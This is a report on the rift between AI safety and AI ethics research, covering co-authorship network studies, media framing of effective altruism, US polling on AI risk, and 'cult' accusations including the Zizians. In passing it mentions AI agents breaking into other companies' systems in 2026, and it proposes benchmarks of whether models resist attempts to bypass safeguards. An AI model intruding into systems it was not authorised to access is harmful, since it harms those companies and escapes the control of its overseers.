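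Governments and foundations continued to address present harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million in August, slightly more than its previous grant, and in November ten American foundations announced over $200 million for work on present harms. Britain's AI Safety Summit the same month fits the critics' account better, since three of its four round tables on risk were about extreme dangers. Nobody knows what these institutions would have done without the warnings about extreme dangers, and a change in funders' priorities could take years to show up in grants.

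### The complaint that AI ethics is hard to turn into engineering

Some safety researchers complain that AI ethics researchers often criticise whole social systems and make recommendations that are hard to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument". For example, an engineer who reads that a hiring system should be just won't know from that what to change in the training data or the code.

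This is a fair criticism of some papers, but AI ethics has also produced practical tools. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) mentions datasheets, which record where a dataset came from and what it is for, and model cards, which describe a model's performance and intended uses. Gebru led the work on datasheets and Mitchell led the work on model cards, both before they responded to the pause letter.

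Other recommendations are not meant for engineers. If a company underpays the people who label its data, a labour inspector can address the problem without any change to the model. Safety researchers can be just as vague, for example when they say that an AI should follow human values without saying whose.

### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller measured the gap by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 venues for machine learning, language processing and AI's social effects. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831 papers. In a trial, the keywords matched most of the relevant papers but also many unrelated ones, so they used a language model to check titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690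 authors.

The researchers called a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, about 45% were pure ethics, and fewer than 10% were mixed. The researchers labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then studied the links among the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers.

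Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join people in the same group. For example, among five safety researchers and five ethics researchers, 12 pairs might have written a paper together, with six pairs in safety, four in ethics, and two made up of one researcher from each group. Ten of the 12 links are within a group, so homophily is 83%. Random pairing would give about 44%, because only 20 of the 45 possible pairs are in the same group.

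The share of links that stay within a group is lower when calculated for each group separately. Six of the eight links involving a safety researcher stay within safety (75%), and four of the six involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics (67%). These shares are lower because each link between the groups is included in both groups' counts but only once in the total.

The real figures are very close, at 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. To test whether chance could explain them, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two null models, which are randomized versions of it. They shuffled the authors' labels but kept the links in one model, and in the other they changed who each author's co-authors were but not how many there were. They repeated each 1,000 times, and the real network had more homophily than nearly all of the random ones.

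This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the papers that link two authors also determine their labels. Two people who write about fairness together both get that paper's ethics keywords, which makes their labels more alike even if neither cares which field a co-author comes from. Both null models remove this similarity, so co-authors would probably look more alike in the real network than in the models even if nobody preferred to work within their own field. A fairer comparison would label each pair of co-authors by the papers they wrote without each other.

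A bigger problem with the 83.1% figure is that it describes people who lean towards safety or ethics, many of whom have worked on both. Roytburg and Miller class 51% of the repeat authors as mixed, a surprisingly large share for two supposedly separate fields. By their definition, a pure safety author can never have written with a pure ethics author, because a shared paper would have given both the same keywords. The links between the two sides must therefore involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side, though Roytburg and Miller do not explain how.

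The keywords could also make the fields look more mixed than they are. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper on racial bias could count as mixed just because it mentions testing a model.

Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This figure is 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are randomized and 77.0% when the links are randomized. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with safety and ethics, because a few people have so many co-authors that they would connect almost any two groups.

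By one measure, AI ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from AI safety researchers, which suggests that AI ethics is scattered as well as separate. Within five co-authorship steps, an ethics researcher can reach 15.0% of other ethics researchers, while a safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random.

These figures don't measure why people work apart. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the distraction and scoping arguments cause this, but separate departments, conferences and funders could have the same effect, even among people who respect each other. Without similar figures for other neighbouring fields, it is also hard to tell whether 83% is unusual.

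Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how AI safety and AI ethics papers treat each other's field, and found that most hardly engage with it and few are hostile. They used a language model to rate 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half on AI safety. Of the 3,536 whose full text they could get, 95.4% hardly engaged with the other field. Another 72 presented both fields' concerns without much discussion of the differences, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 tried to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to try to discredit the other side (1.48% against 0.34%).

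These numbers depend on hard judgements. The model's ratings at first agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, but agreed more closely after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings. Even if the true share of hostile papers were three times as high, it would still be under 3%.

The two fields connect most often over values. About 31% of the papers that tried to connect them dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Typically, such a paper starts with a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, and discusses whose preferences the model should learn. Hostile papers often discuss the same subject but express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into one target. No paper in the connecting or hostile groups dealt with making models robust to attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers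 did. A safety researcher looking for a collaborator in AI ethics would probably have more success with a project on values than one on robustness to attack.

### Whether the divide is older than the label

If safety and ethics researchers were just as separate before 2023, the TESCREAL label did not create the divide. Roytburg and Miller's study does not show whether they were, because it gives the number of papers for each year but calculates homophily only once, for the whole period. The same data could be used to compare homophily in 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the label, since ChatGPT changed what both fields worked on at about the same time.

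The disagreement predates the pause letter. Hoes and Gilardi trace the worry that existential risk distracts from AI's present harms to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* described present harms and existential risk as "two seemingly distinct areas of study", and Gebru attacked effective altruists' approach to AI safety in *Wired*. Critics were already linking the letter's backers to longtermism and eugenics when it appeared, according to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*.

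The label therefore named an existing quarrel and may have made it worse. A researcher who thinks AI safety has the wrong priorities can still write a paper with someone in the field, but she has a moral reason to refuse if she comes to believe that the field continues the work of eugenicists. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have refused for that reason. Someone could survey AI ethics researchers, asking whether they had turned down a joint project with safety researchers, and why, before mentioning any ideology.

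### What has made joint work possible

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tried to connect the fields by arguing that AI's present harms can make other existential risks worse. On this view, someone who fears extinction has a selfish reason to care about the harms that AI ethics researchers study, even without believing in superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute cited their paper in the pause letter, alongside "Stochastic Parrots". Although her paper linked the two fields, Shiri Dori-Hacohen was as unhappy as Mitchell about the citation. She objected that AI does not need human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as climate change, and that important risks short of extinction don't get "Hollywood-level attention".

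The most ambitious joint organization is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose president is Stuart Russell. Its founders incorporated it in November 2024 and held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025. It now has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has also joined.

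Some people at the first conference would have seemed unlikely guests two years earlier. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* names Mitchell alongside Hinton among those who shared Russell's sense of urgency. Crawford, who had warned about misdirected fears in 2016, also gave a presentation, according to the technology and peace foundation ICT4Peace. Others had always been close to both sides. Rotenberg had signed the pause letter and, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, spoke on AI governance at the association's 2026 meeting.

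The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) probably appeals to both fields partly because its name puts them on equal terms and its conference hosts, the OECD and UNESCO, belong to neither camp. It also calls for enforceable rules that go beyond companies' voluntary commitments, as both camps did in 2023. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the association issued a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies at the end of its first conference.

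Much of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. It announced a grant of $1.85 million five days before the first conference and another $1.95 million in July 2026. A critic who judges AI safety by its funders could treat this as a reason to stay away. Mitchell attended, though she may not have known about the grant. Her attendance at least shows that someone can publicly attack an organisation's letter and still appear at an event it helps to fund.

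Speaking at the same conference is much easier for safety and ethics researchers than working together on a research project. Roytburg and Miller, who addressed their study to the association's members, point out that even the association's calls for papers tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. People can attend such a conference for years without having to answer anyone from the other field.

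Roytburg and Miller want some conference tracks to require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together. They also suggest shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They further suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in the audits that AI ethics researchers want. A safety researcher could help an auditor find out why a hiring system marks women down, even if the two disagree about extinction risk.

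## News coverage and public opinion

Most voters have never read Gebru and Torres or met an AI safety researcher, so if ideological critiques have changed the public's view of AI safety, they have probably done so through the news. This would require journalists to connect AI safety with effective altruism or the other movements Gebru and Torres criticize, and readers to think worse of AI safety as a result.

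### Eight articles from autumn 2026

Researchers can measure news coverage with a content analysis. They collect all the articles on a subject from a fixed list of outlets, and at least two people independently answer the same questions about each one. To see whether the Trump administration's campaign changed reporting, they could compare articles about AI risk from before and after Trump's post of 14 September 2026. If a tenth of the articles mentioned EA before that date and a fifth did afterwards, they would need about 200 articles from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

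The table below is a much rougher comparison of eight hand-picked articles from September to November 2026. All eight discuss EA, so they can't show how often journalists bring it up, but they show how differently writers handle it. For example, Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) warned readers of the site Tech Policy Press about "the cult of AI" three days after Trump's post, while Singer defended a movement he had helped to launch.

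| Article | What it groups together | Voices and evidence | Treatment of the arguments about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar, *The Free Press*, 14 September | EA and AI safety | Bankman-Fried's fraud, Lenin's vanguard | Attacks the values and motives behind the warnings |
| Maréchal, Tech Policy Press, 17 September | The seven TESCREAL movements and the "Dark Enlightenment" | Gebru, Torres, Becker and other critics of the industry | Calls the belief system "bonkers" |
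| Torres, newsletter, 18 September | EA and Anthropic | Bankman-Fried, a former colleague | Concentrates on how effective altruists behave |
| Forlini, *Fortune*, 23 September | EA and "AI doomerism" | Trump's officials, a poll, a survey of effective altruists | Explains why people fear losing control of AI |
| Gyauch-Lewis, *The New Republic*, 12 October | EA and Silicon Valley's elite | The Pentagon's slogan, the FTX fraud | Explains EA by the interests of the rich |
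| Singer, newsletter, 20 October | EA and AI safety, both of which he defends | The White House memo, polls, charity figures | Cites hacks by AI agents as proof of foresight |
| Williams, AI Frontiers, 19 November | EA, AI companies and "successionists" | Ties between EA and the industry | Accepts that AI could kill everyone |
| Davis, Jacobin, 23 November | EA and AI safety groups | Grant totals, Anthropic's valuation | Doubts that safety research can succeed, but leaves aside how great the danger is |

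Critics usually target effective altruism, but Maréchal criticizes the whole TESCREAL bundle, along with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement. She complains that most political and media elites avoid the subject. She also admits that some of her peers in civil society find the acronym "a turn-off", and she is happy to use another name, such as Becker's "the ideology of technological salvation". The acronym may therefore put off people who would otherwise listen to the critique.

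Bankman-Fried and FTX still shape how writers present EA, four years after the company collapsed. Sankar, Torres and Gyauch-Lewis all mention the fraud. *Jacobin* illustrated Davis's article, which is mainly about grants, with a photograph of Caroline Ellison leaving court. Ellison ran Bankman-Fried's trading company and, according to the caption, was recently hired by Manifund, an EA fundraising body. *The New Republic* used a picture of Yudkowsky protesting outside OpenAI's offices to illustrate an article arguing that Silicon Valley's elite adopted EA to justify its own wealth. The picture suits that argument poorly, since Yudkowsky wants to shut down the elite's most valuable business.

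Overall, a reader would learn more from these articles about the people who warn of AI than about whether they are right. Davis and Singer discuss the substance of the warnings more than most. It is reasonable to write about a movement without trying to settle how dangerous AI is, but a voter who had read only the other articles would have to judge the warnings largely by the associates of the people who make them.

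Torres and Maréchal both make "cult" a central charge, but against different people. Torres means effective altruists, and recalls a colleague at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk calling the movement "the devil" in 2019. Maréchal mostly means billionaires who want to build superintelligence, and her main example is Musk. She says this cult wants to automate away people's work and replace democracy with the rule of a few rich men. An AI safety advocate who wants Musk's company to stop could agree with much of that, but a reader of both articles might easily conclude that the advocate and Musk belong to the same cult.

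Other reporting on AI risk has little to do with ideology. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report on a poll, quotes a science teacher in Utah who is frustrated that Trump won't regulate AI companies, and a truck driver in Minnesota who imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway all day and night. *Fortune*, which had published Forlini's article two weeks earlier, also ran this report, under the title *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A regular reader of the magazine could therefore have encountered the danger of AI in a story about a strange philosophy or in one about a truck driver's job.

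### How few Americans know of effective altruism

Puel introduces effective altruism to French readers as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. American survey data strongly support the "least known" part of that description.

The best figures come from Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a survey of American adults. The first wave, between July and September 2024, had 4,890 respondents, and the second, between February and April 2025, had about 5,600. Rethink Priorities adjusted the results to match the adult population on age, sex, income, education, race, region and party.

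In the second wave, 12% of adults said they had heard of effective altruism (EA). But 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had invented to identify people who tick whatever sounds plausible. Rethink Priorities therefore asked anyone who claimed to understand EA to explain it. It estimates that 1% to 2% of adults knew what EA was under a lenient standard, which required only an allusion to some of the core ideas, and about 1% or less under a strict standard, which required a clear reference to a core idea or to people in the movement.

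Few people have heard of the ideas and people that critics write about most. Only 5% of respondents claimed to have heard of longtermism, fewer than claimed to know a made-up term. Only 1% to 2% claimed to have heard of MacAskill or Bostrom, about the same as for a made-up name. Bankman-Fried was much better known, at 20%, although fewer people recognised him and FTX than in 2024.

Months of headlines about the FTX fraud apparently taught very few people what effective altruism (EA) is. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that in an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19% claimed to know of EA and at most 2.6% really did. In a later survey, designed to see whether the scandal had raised awareness, about 16% claimed to know of it.

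Rethink Priorities has close ties to effective altruism (EA). It runs the EA Survey, and its *Pulse* reports discuss which groups might be receptive to EA's ideas. These ties give it a reason to want flattering results, but the awareness figures are hardly flattering. Without the invented term and the written explanations, it could have reported that one American in eight had heard of EA.

The survey's results on attitudes toward effective altruism (EA) need more caution because they come from a small group. Only 1% to 2% of the 5,600 respondents, or 56 to 112 people, really knew of EA. Of these, 65% to 70% were positive about it and 20% to 28% were negative. With 80 people, a result of 24% negative has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

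People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism (EA) lower than those who had not, at 4.4 against 5.6 under the strict standard and 4.5 against 5.5 under the lenient one. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear that FTX caused them, because people who follow financial scandals may already have been more suspicious of rich philanthropists. The first wave offers more direct evidence. Nine of the people who explained what EA was mentioned FTX. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of the people in that group who did.

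### An upper limit on informed dislike

These figures put a rough limit on how much EA's reputation could have hurt AI safety with the general public. Between 1% and 2% of adults knew what EA was, and 20% to 28% of those people viewed it negatively. That means between 0.2% and 0.6% of adults, or roughly half a million to one and a half million people, knew what EA was and disliked it.

If every one of them had rejected AI safety purely because of its link to EA, support for AI safety would have been less than one percentage point higher without the link. That difference is too small for an ordinary poll of 1,000 people to detect. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. The last two rows use invented numbers for the effect the 2026 campaign might have had.

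| Assumption | Adults who know of EA | Share of them who dislike it | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate, early 2025 | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| High estimate, early 2025 | 2% | 28% | 0.6% |
| Everyone who claimed to know of EA counts | 12% | 28% | 3.4% |
| The campaign raises awareness to 10% | 10% | 28% | 2.8% |
| It also makes half of them hostile | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |

In the fourth row, the campaign has introduced EA to many more people, some of whom dislike it, but nobody who already knew of the movement has changed their mind. Forlini wonders whether branding EA an enemy of America will neutralise it or give it the biggest platform it has ever had. It could do both, since the numbers of supporters and opponents can rise together.

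The limit applies only to people who knowingly reject effective altruism (EA). Someone can distrust "doomers" or Silicon Valley billionaires without having heard of EA, and questions about EA would not measure that distrust.

Public polling also provides little evidence about the views of people with unusual influence. Awareness of EA was higher among adults aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and graduates of certain elite universities, and men were two to three times as likely as women to know of it. Many congressional aides, journalists and AI researchers fit that description. If a senator's adviser dislikes effective altruists and talks the senator out of supporting a bill, the damage to AI safety could be considerable, but the adviser would count as only one person in a poll. Public polling therefore can't rule out serious harm to AI safety's standing in Washington or San Francisco.

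### What people like and dislike by name

Most people had no opinion of EA until Rethink Priorities gave them a short description of it. In the second wave, 57% of those who had not heard of EA reacted positively to the description, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. It described effective altruists as people who use evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and mentioned AI only at the end, as an example of a long-term risk. A Trump official would have described the movement less favorably, so 57% is probably close to the best reception EA could get.

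Republicans were less positive than Democrats well before the administration's campaign. In early 2025, half of Republicans were positive and 10% were negative, compared with 67% and 4% of Democrats. Support had fallen in both parties since 2024, when 59% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats were positive. If the next survey wave shows another drop among Republicans, some of it may be a continuation of this earlier decline.

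Rethink Priorities also ran three pilot studies on how people respond to different names and descriptions. In the study most relevant to AI safety's reputation, about 1,200 British adults rated a list of causes and movements, each with a short description. AI safety scored 6.0 out of 7, and global catastrophic risk reduction scored about the same. Effective giving scored 5.65, and effective altruism and action on climate change scored similarly. Longtermism came last by a wide margin, at 4.75. About 78% of people would be expected to rate AI safety above longtermism.

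Critics often treat AI safety as longtermism put into practice, but the British public evidently liked AI safety much better than longtermism. The result surprised users of the prediction site Manifold, who had given effective giving a 72% chance of beating AI safety.

A second study tested whether people disliked the word "longtermism" or the idea. Rethink Priorities randomly split about 2,100 American adults into three groups, which rated movements by name, by description or by both. Most movements were more popular when people saw a description, mainly because fewer people were neutral. Longtermism was rated poorly in all three groups, so a better name would probably not make it popular, at least with the study's description, which mentioned influencing a future "hundreds or thousands of years away".

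The third study showed about 1,400 Americans either a mild or a more provocative description of each cause, chosen at random. The mild description of AI risk was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the provocative one mentioned human extinction. Provocative descriptions were generally less popular, with large drops for ending factory farming and for the welfare of digital minds. Digital minds did poorly even in the mild version. Critics who want to turn the public against AI safety therefore have reason to talk about digital minds and the distant future, as Torres does, and advocates have reason to talk about research and regulation.

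But liking a name is very different from hearing it attacked. Someone who likes "AI safety" may be thinking of a car that doesn't crash, and the descriptions don't tell them who funds the research or what its founders hoped for. An attack supplies that information, often from a politician the listener already trusts or detests. The British participants also rated every item on the list, which invited them to compare, whereas people ordinarily tend to meet one name at a time, without a worse-looking one beside it. Rethink Priorities describes all three studies as pilots and warns against relying too heavily on them.

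The first wave of *Pulse* asked people what they thought of three unlabelled positions on AI. Respondents agreed most with the AI safety position, that AI could seriously endanger humanity and needs research and oversight, or even a pause. They gave some support to the AI ethics position, that people should worry less about speculative dangers and more about harms such as biased algorithms and lost privacy. They tended to reject the accelerationist position, that AI should be developed as fast as possible. Most people had not yet heard of any of these movements.

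### Opinion before and after the 2026 campaign

The *Politico* poll, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk, ended too early to show much effect from the attacks on EA, although Forlini treats it as a sign that worry grew after they began. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), the polling company Public First questioned people online from 13 to 15 September. Trump's post appeared on the 14th. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) carried the results on the 16th, which confirms that the fieldwork ended early.

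The poll is more useful as a picture of opinion when the campaign began. Sputnik reports that 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and only 7% saw none. When Public First asked about pausing the development of more advanced AI, 48% were in favour and 31% wanted it to continue. People were more evenly split on the administration's favourite argument. If making AI safer meant that the United States fell behind other countries, 43% would accept that, while 37% would rather take the risk and stay ahead.

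*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. The table gives the percentage of respondents who said AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 60% | 54% |
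| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 58% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Companies should slow down or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | Leaners counted with parties | 54% |
| *The Economist*/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 74% | 59% |

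The wording of a poll question can greatly affect the results. Support for slowing down or stopping was 22 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in CBS's, though the two were little more than a week apart. Quinnipiac's question mentioned evaluating safety, which makes a delay sound temporary and sensible. CBS asked more bluntly what companies should do about the speed of research. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Any effect of the campaign would have to be very large to be detectable amid differences like these.

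In a Fox poll in January, 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too quickly, and in an AP-NORC poll in late September, 54% said it was developing too fast. Among Democrats, the figure rose from 64% to 76%. The polls are only roughly comparable, since Fox asked registered voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its development. But the Republican figure should probably have fallen if the administration had persuaded many Republicans that effective altruists invented the worry. We can't conclude that the administration's campaign had no effect, because the figure might have fallen if AI agents had not broken into other companies' systems over the summer.

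### A growing gap between the parties

The gap between left and right has widened, but much of it opened before September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the share of liberals who worry about AI wiping out humanity rising from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov had published these figures by 15 September, the day after Trump's post, so the campaign can't have caused the change.

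Surveys from the years between are less clear about when this happened. In the first wave of *Pulse*, in 2024, Republicans and Democrats rated the importance of AI risk similarly but were far apart on climate change. Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Its data came from October 2025, according to Travis M., who wrote the study's longer report. The study combined 16 concerns, which could hide a split over extinction alone. Another survey from before the campaign, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans worried about some technology ending the human race.

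A week after Trump's post, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The campaign may have widened an existing split between the parties. Trump's opponents could have become more worried because he called the danger a hoax, and his supporters less worried. To isolate the campaign's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in the same way shortly before and after 14 September and compared the change in each party.

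The split is a problem for AI safety advocates even if the campaign didn't cause it. Worry about AI could come to be seen as a liberal concern, as worry about climate change has. Effective altruists lean heavily to the left, so their prominence in the field would then make it easier for Republican politicians to dismiss the whole subject. So far, though, Republican voters still share the worry. In three of the four polls with figures by party, most Republicans said AI was moving too fast.

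The administration does not seem to have persuaded the wider public either. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that people were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humanity. AI safety and AI ethics researchers both address the fear that people will misuse AI, which someone can hold without believing in superintelligence.

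### Whether opinion of effective altruism itself changed

None of these polls measured what Americans think of effective altruists, so they can't show whether the attacks damaged the movement. Someone who told Quinnipiac that AI threatens human survival could also believe that effective altruists are sinister.

Singer cites an *Economist* article of 1 October for his statement that most people familiar with the tenets of effective altruism (EA) support it. He doesn't say in his summary how many people that was, or whether they already knew of EA or had just read a description. In *Pulse*, both groups were mostly positive in early 2025, so a majority in October 2026 would be consistent with no change, a modest fall or a modest rise.

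Rethink Priorities could answer the question better with a new wave of *Pulse*, because it would be repeating its own questions. The most informative number would be the share of adults who can explain EA. If that share has stayed at 1% or 2%, the campaign mostly reached people who already followed politics or technology closely. If it has risen to 10%, the written explanations would show what the newcomers had learned, and whether they associate EA with malaria nets, Bankman-Fried or a plot against American AI.

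Few people seem to put AI first when they think about politics, however worried they are about it. In an Economist/YouGov poll (2026) of 1,403 registered voters, conducted between 10 and 12 October, 22% named inflation as the most important problem facing the country, 14% named presidential leadership and 12% named the economy. AI did not have its own category, and only 2% of answers fell under "other". Politicians who expect most voters to choose on prices can safely ignore a majority that wants AI to slow down. They may pay more attention to the aides, donors and campaigners who care intensely about AI, who are also the people most likely to have heard of effective altruism and to have an opinion about it.

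## The word 'cult' and earlier movements that met it

Torres published "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why" in December 2025, and by the following autumn the word "cult" had spread well beyond the left. Maréchal warned of a "cult of AI" on 17 September 2026, and Torres called effective altruists a cult again the next day. The *New York Post* called effective altruists a "wacky cult", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

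Maréchal uses "cult" for the beliefs of AI billionaires, while Torres's September article is mainly about hypocrisy among effective altruists. Torres compares EA's leaders to televangelists who preach modesty and live in mansions. MacAskill and others praised Bankman-Fried's humble lifestyle while he lived in a $35 million penthouse, and MacAskill celebrated a book release at a restaurant where dinner cost $438 a head.

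Gyges (2026) directs the charge at AI safety itself in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*. Gyges claims that a sex cult around Yudkowsky is at the centre of the field and that everyone else who works on AI safety is a "smokescreen" for it. This claim is almost impossible to refute, because even a researcher in London who has never met Yudkowsky would count as part of the smokescreen.

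People fear cults because a cult takes over its members' lives and might make them do terrible things, not because of odd beliefs or expensive dinners. At least one group with roots in the rationalist community may fit that description.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group around Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a blogger who took part in the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community in the 2010s. LaSota's writing drew on rationalist ideas about AI and decision theory, but the group came to see the community's main organisations as enemies. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others who were protesting in robes and masks at a retreat held by the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning.

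Authorities have linked the Zizians to six deaths since 2022, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). One member died during an attack on a California landlord, who was later killed. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead at their Pennsylvania home. A shootout on a Vermont highway killed Border Patrol agent David Maland and a second member of the group.

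The criminal cases are moving slowly. Prosecutors charged Zajko with her parents' murder in June 2026, and she denies any involvement. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. In July, her lawyer complained that prosecutors had shared little evidence after 18 months, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). LaSota faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive, and *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she will act as her own lawyer. In court filings, LaSota's lawyers have said that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends are a cult.

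Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, writes in the *Washington Examiner* that the group's one shared mission is to stop the rise of AI. That mission does not explain the deaths well, because the landlord, married couple and border guard who died were not building AI, and killing them could not have slowed it down. ABC News describes a wider mixture of radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

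The rationalist community gave the Zizians some of their ideas and a place to meet, so its organisers have good reason to ask what they could have noticed sooner. But the Zizians had fallen out with that community years before most of the deaths, so they are poor evidence of how an ordinary safety researcher lives.

### What makes a group controlling

Scholars disagree about whether to use the word "cult". Most people who study new religions avoid it because they consider it an insult, according to the encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements*. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update on Cults* (1996) reports that many mental health professionals are comfortable with it, perhaps because they see more of the people such groups have hurt. The update also lists four features that researchers have measured in cultic groups: compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency.

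*Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* reports how Italian psychologists described abusive groups in their own words. Of the 194 who answered, 54% mentioned manipulation or control and 49% mentioned isolation. Fewer mentioned a strong leader (27%) or rigid thinking (14%). Most of their answers were about how a group treats its members, which has little to do with how strange its doctrines sound.

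"Mind control" is the most disputed feature. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argues that people who join new religions are mostly looking for something and that most of them soon leave. More than 57,000 people joined the Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but only about 3,000 adult members remained, so any brainwashing by its leaders mostly failed to keep people in the group. The sociologist Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church for years, also says in *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* that such groups keep their members less well than other social groups do.

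Richardson is right that members' ability to leave counts against the stronger claims about brainwashing. But people who leave may have lost years of their lives, their savings or their families, so a high drop-out rate doesn't show that a group is harmless.

The sociologist Janja Lalich offers criteria that don't require brainwashing. In *Bounded Choice* (2004), she compared Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997, with a Marxist party she had belonged to. She found four features in both and argued that a group becomes dangerous when these features reinforce one another until members can hardly imagine acting against the group. The table applies the four features to effective altruists and rationalists.

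| Lalich's feature | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Charismatic authority: a leader whom members feel bound to follow | Yudkowsky and MacAskill have shaped what many members believe and what work they do | Nobody can give the whole movement orders, and MacAskill publicly criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book |
| A transcendent belief system: an explanation of everything, with a demand for personal change | Some members believe that they are helping to save humanity, and many have changed careers | Members are divided on longtermism and on how much AI matters |
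| Systems of control: rules, rewards and punishments | A few donors pay for much of the work, and some of Cremer and Kemp's reviewers warned that critics could lose funding | Anyone can leave without permission, and no authority sets rules for daily life |
| Systems of influence: pressure from peers and a shared culture | Members share jargon, parties and sometimes houses | The EA Forum publishes harsh criticism, and in 2022 it offered $100,000 in prizes for more |

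EA as a whole falls well short of Lalich's description of a cult. Torres spent ten years in the movement, then left and became its best-known critic, which counts against the label. But the third row fits uncomfortably well. Someone whose salary, visa and flat all depend on people in the same circle could find it very hard to leave, even though no rule forbids it.

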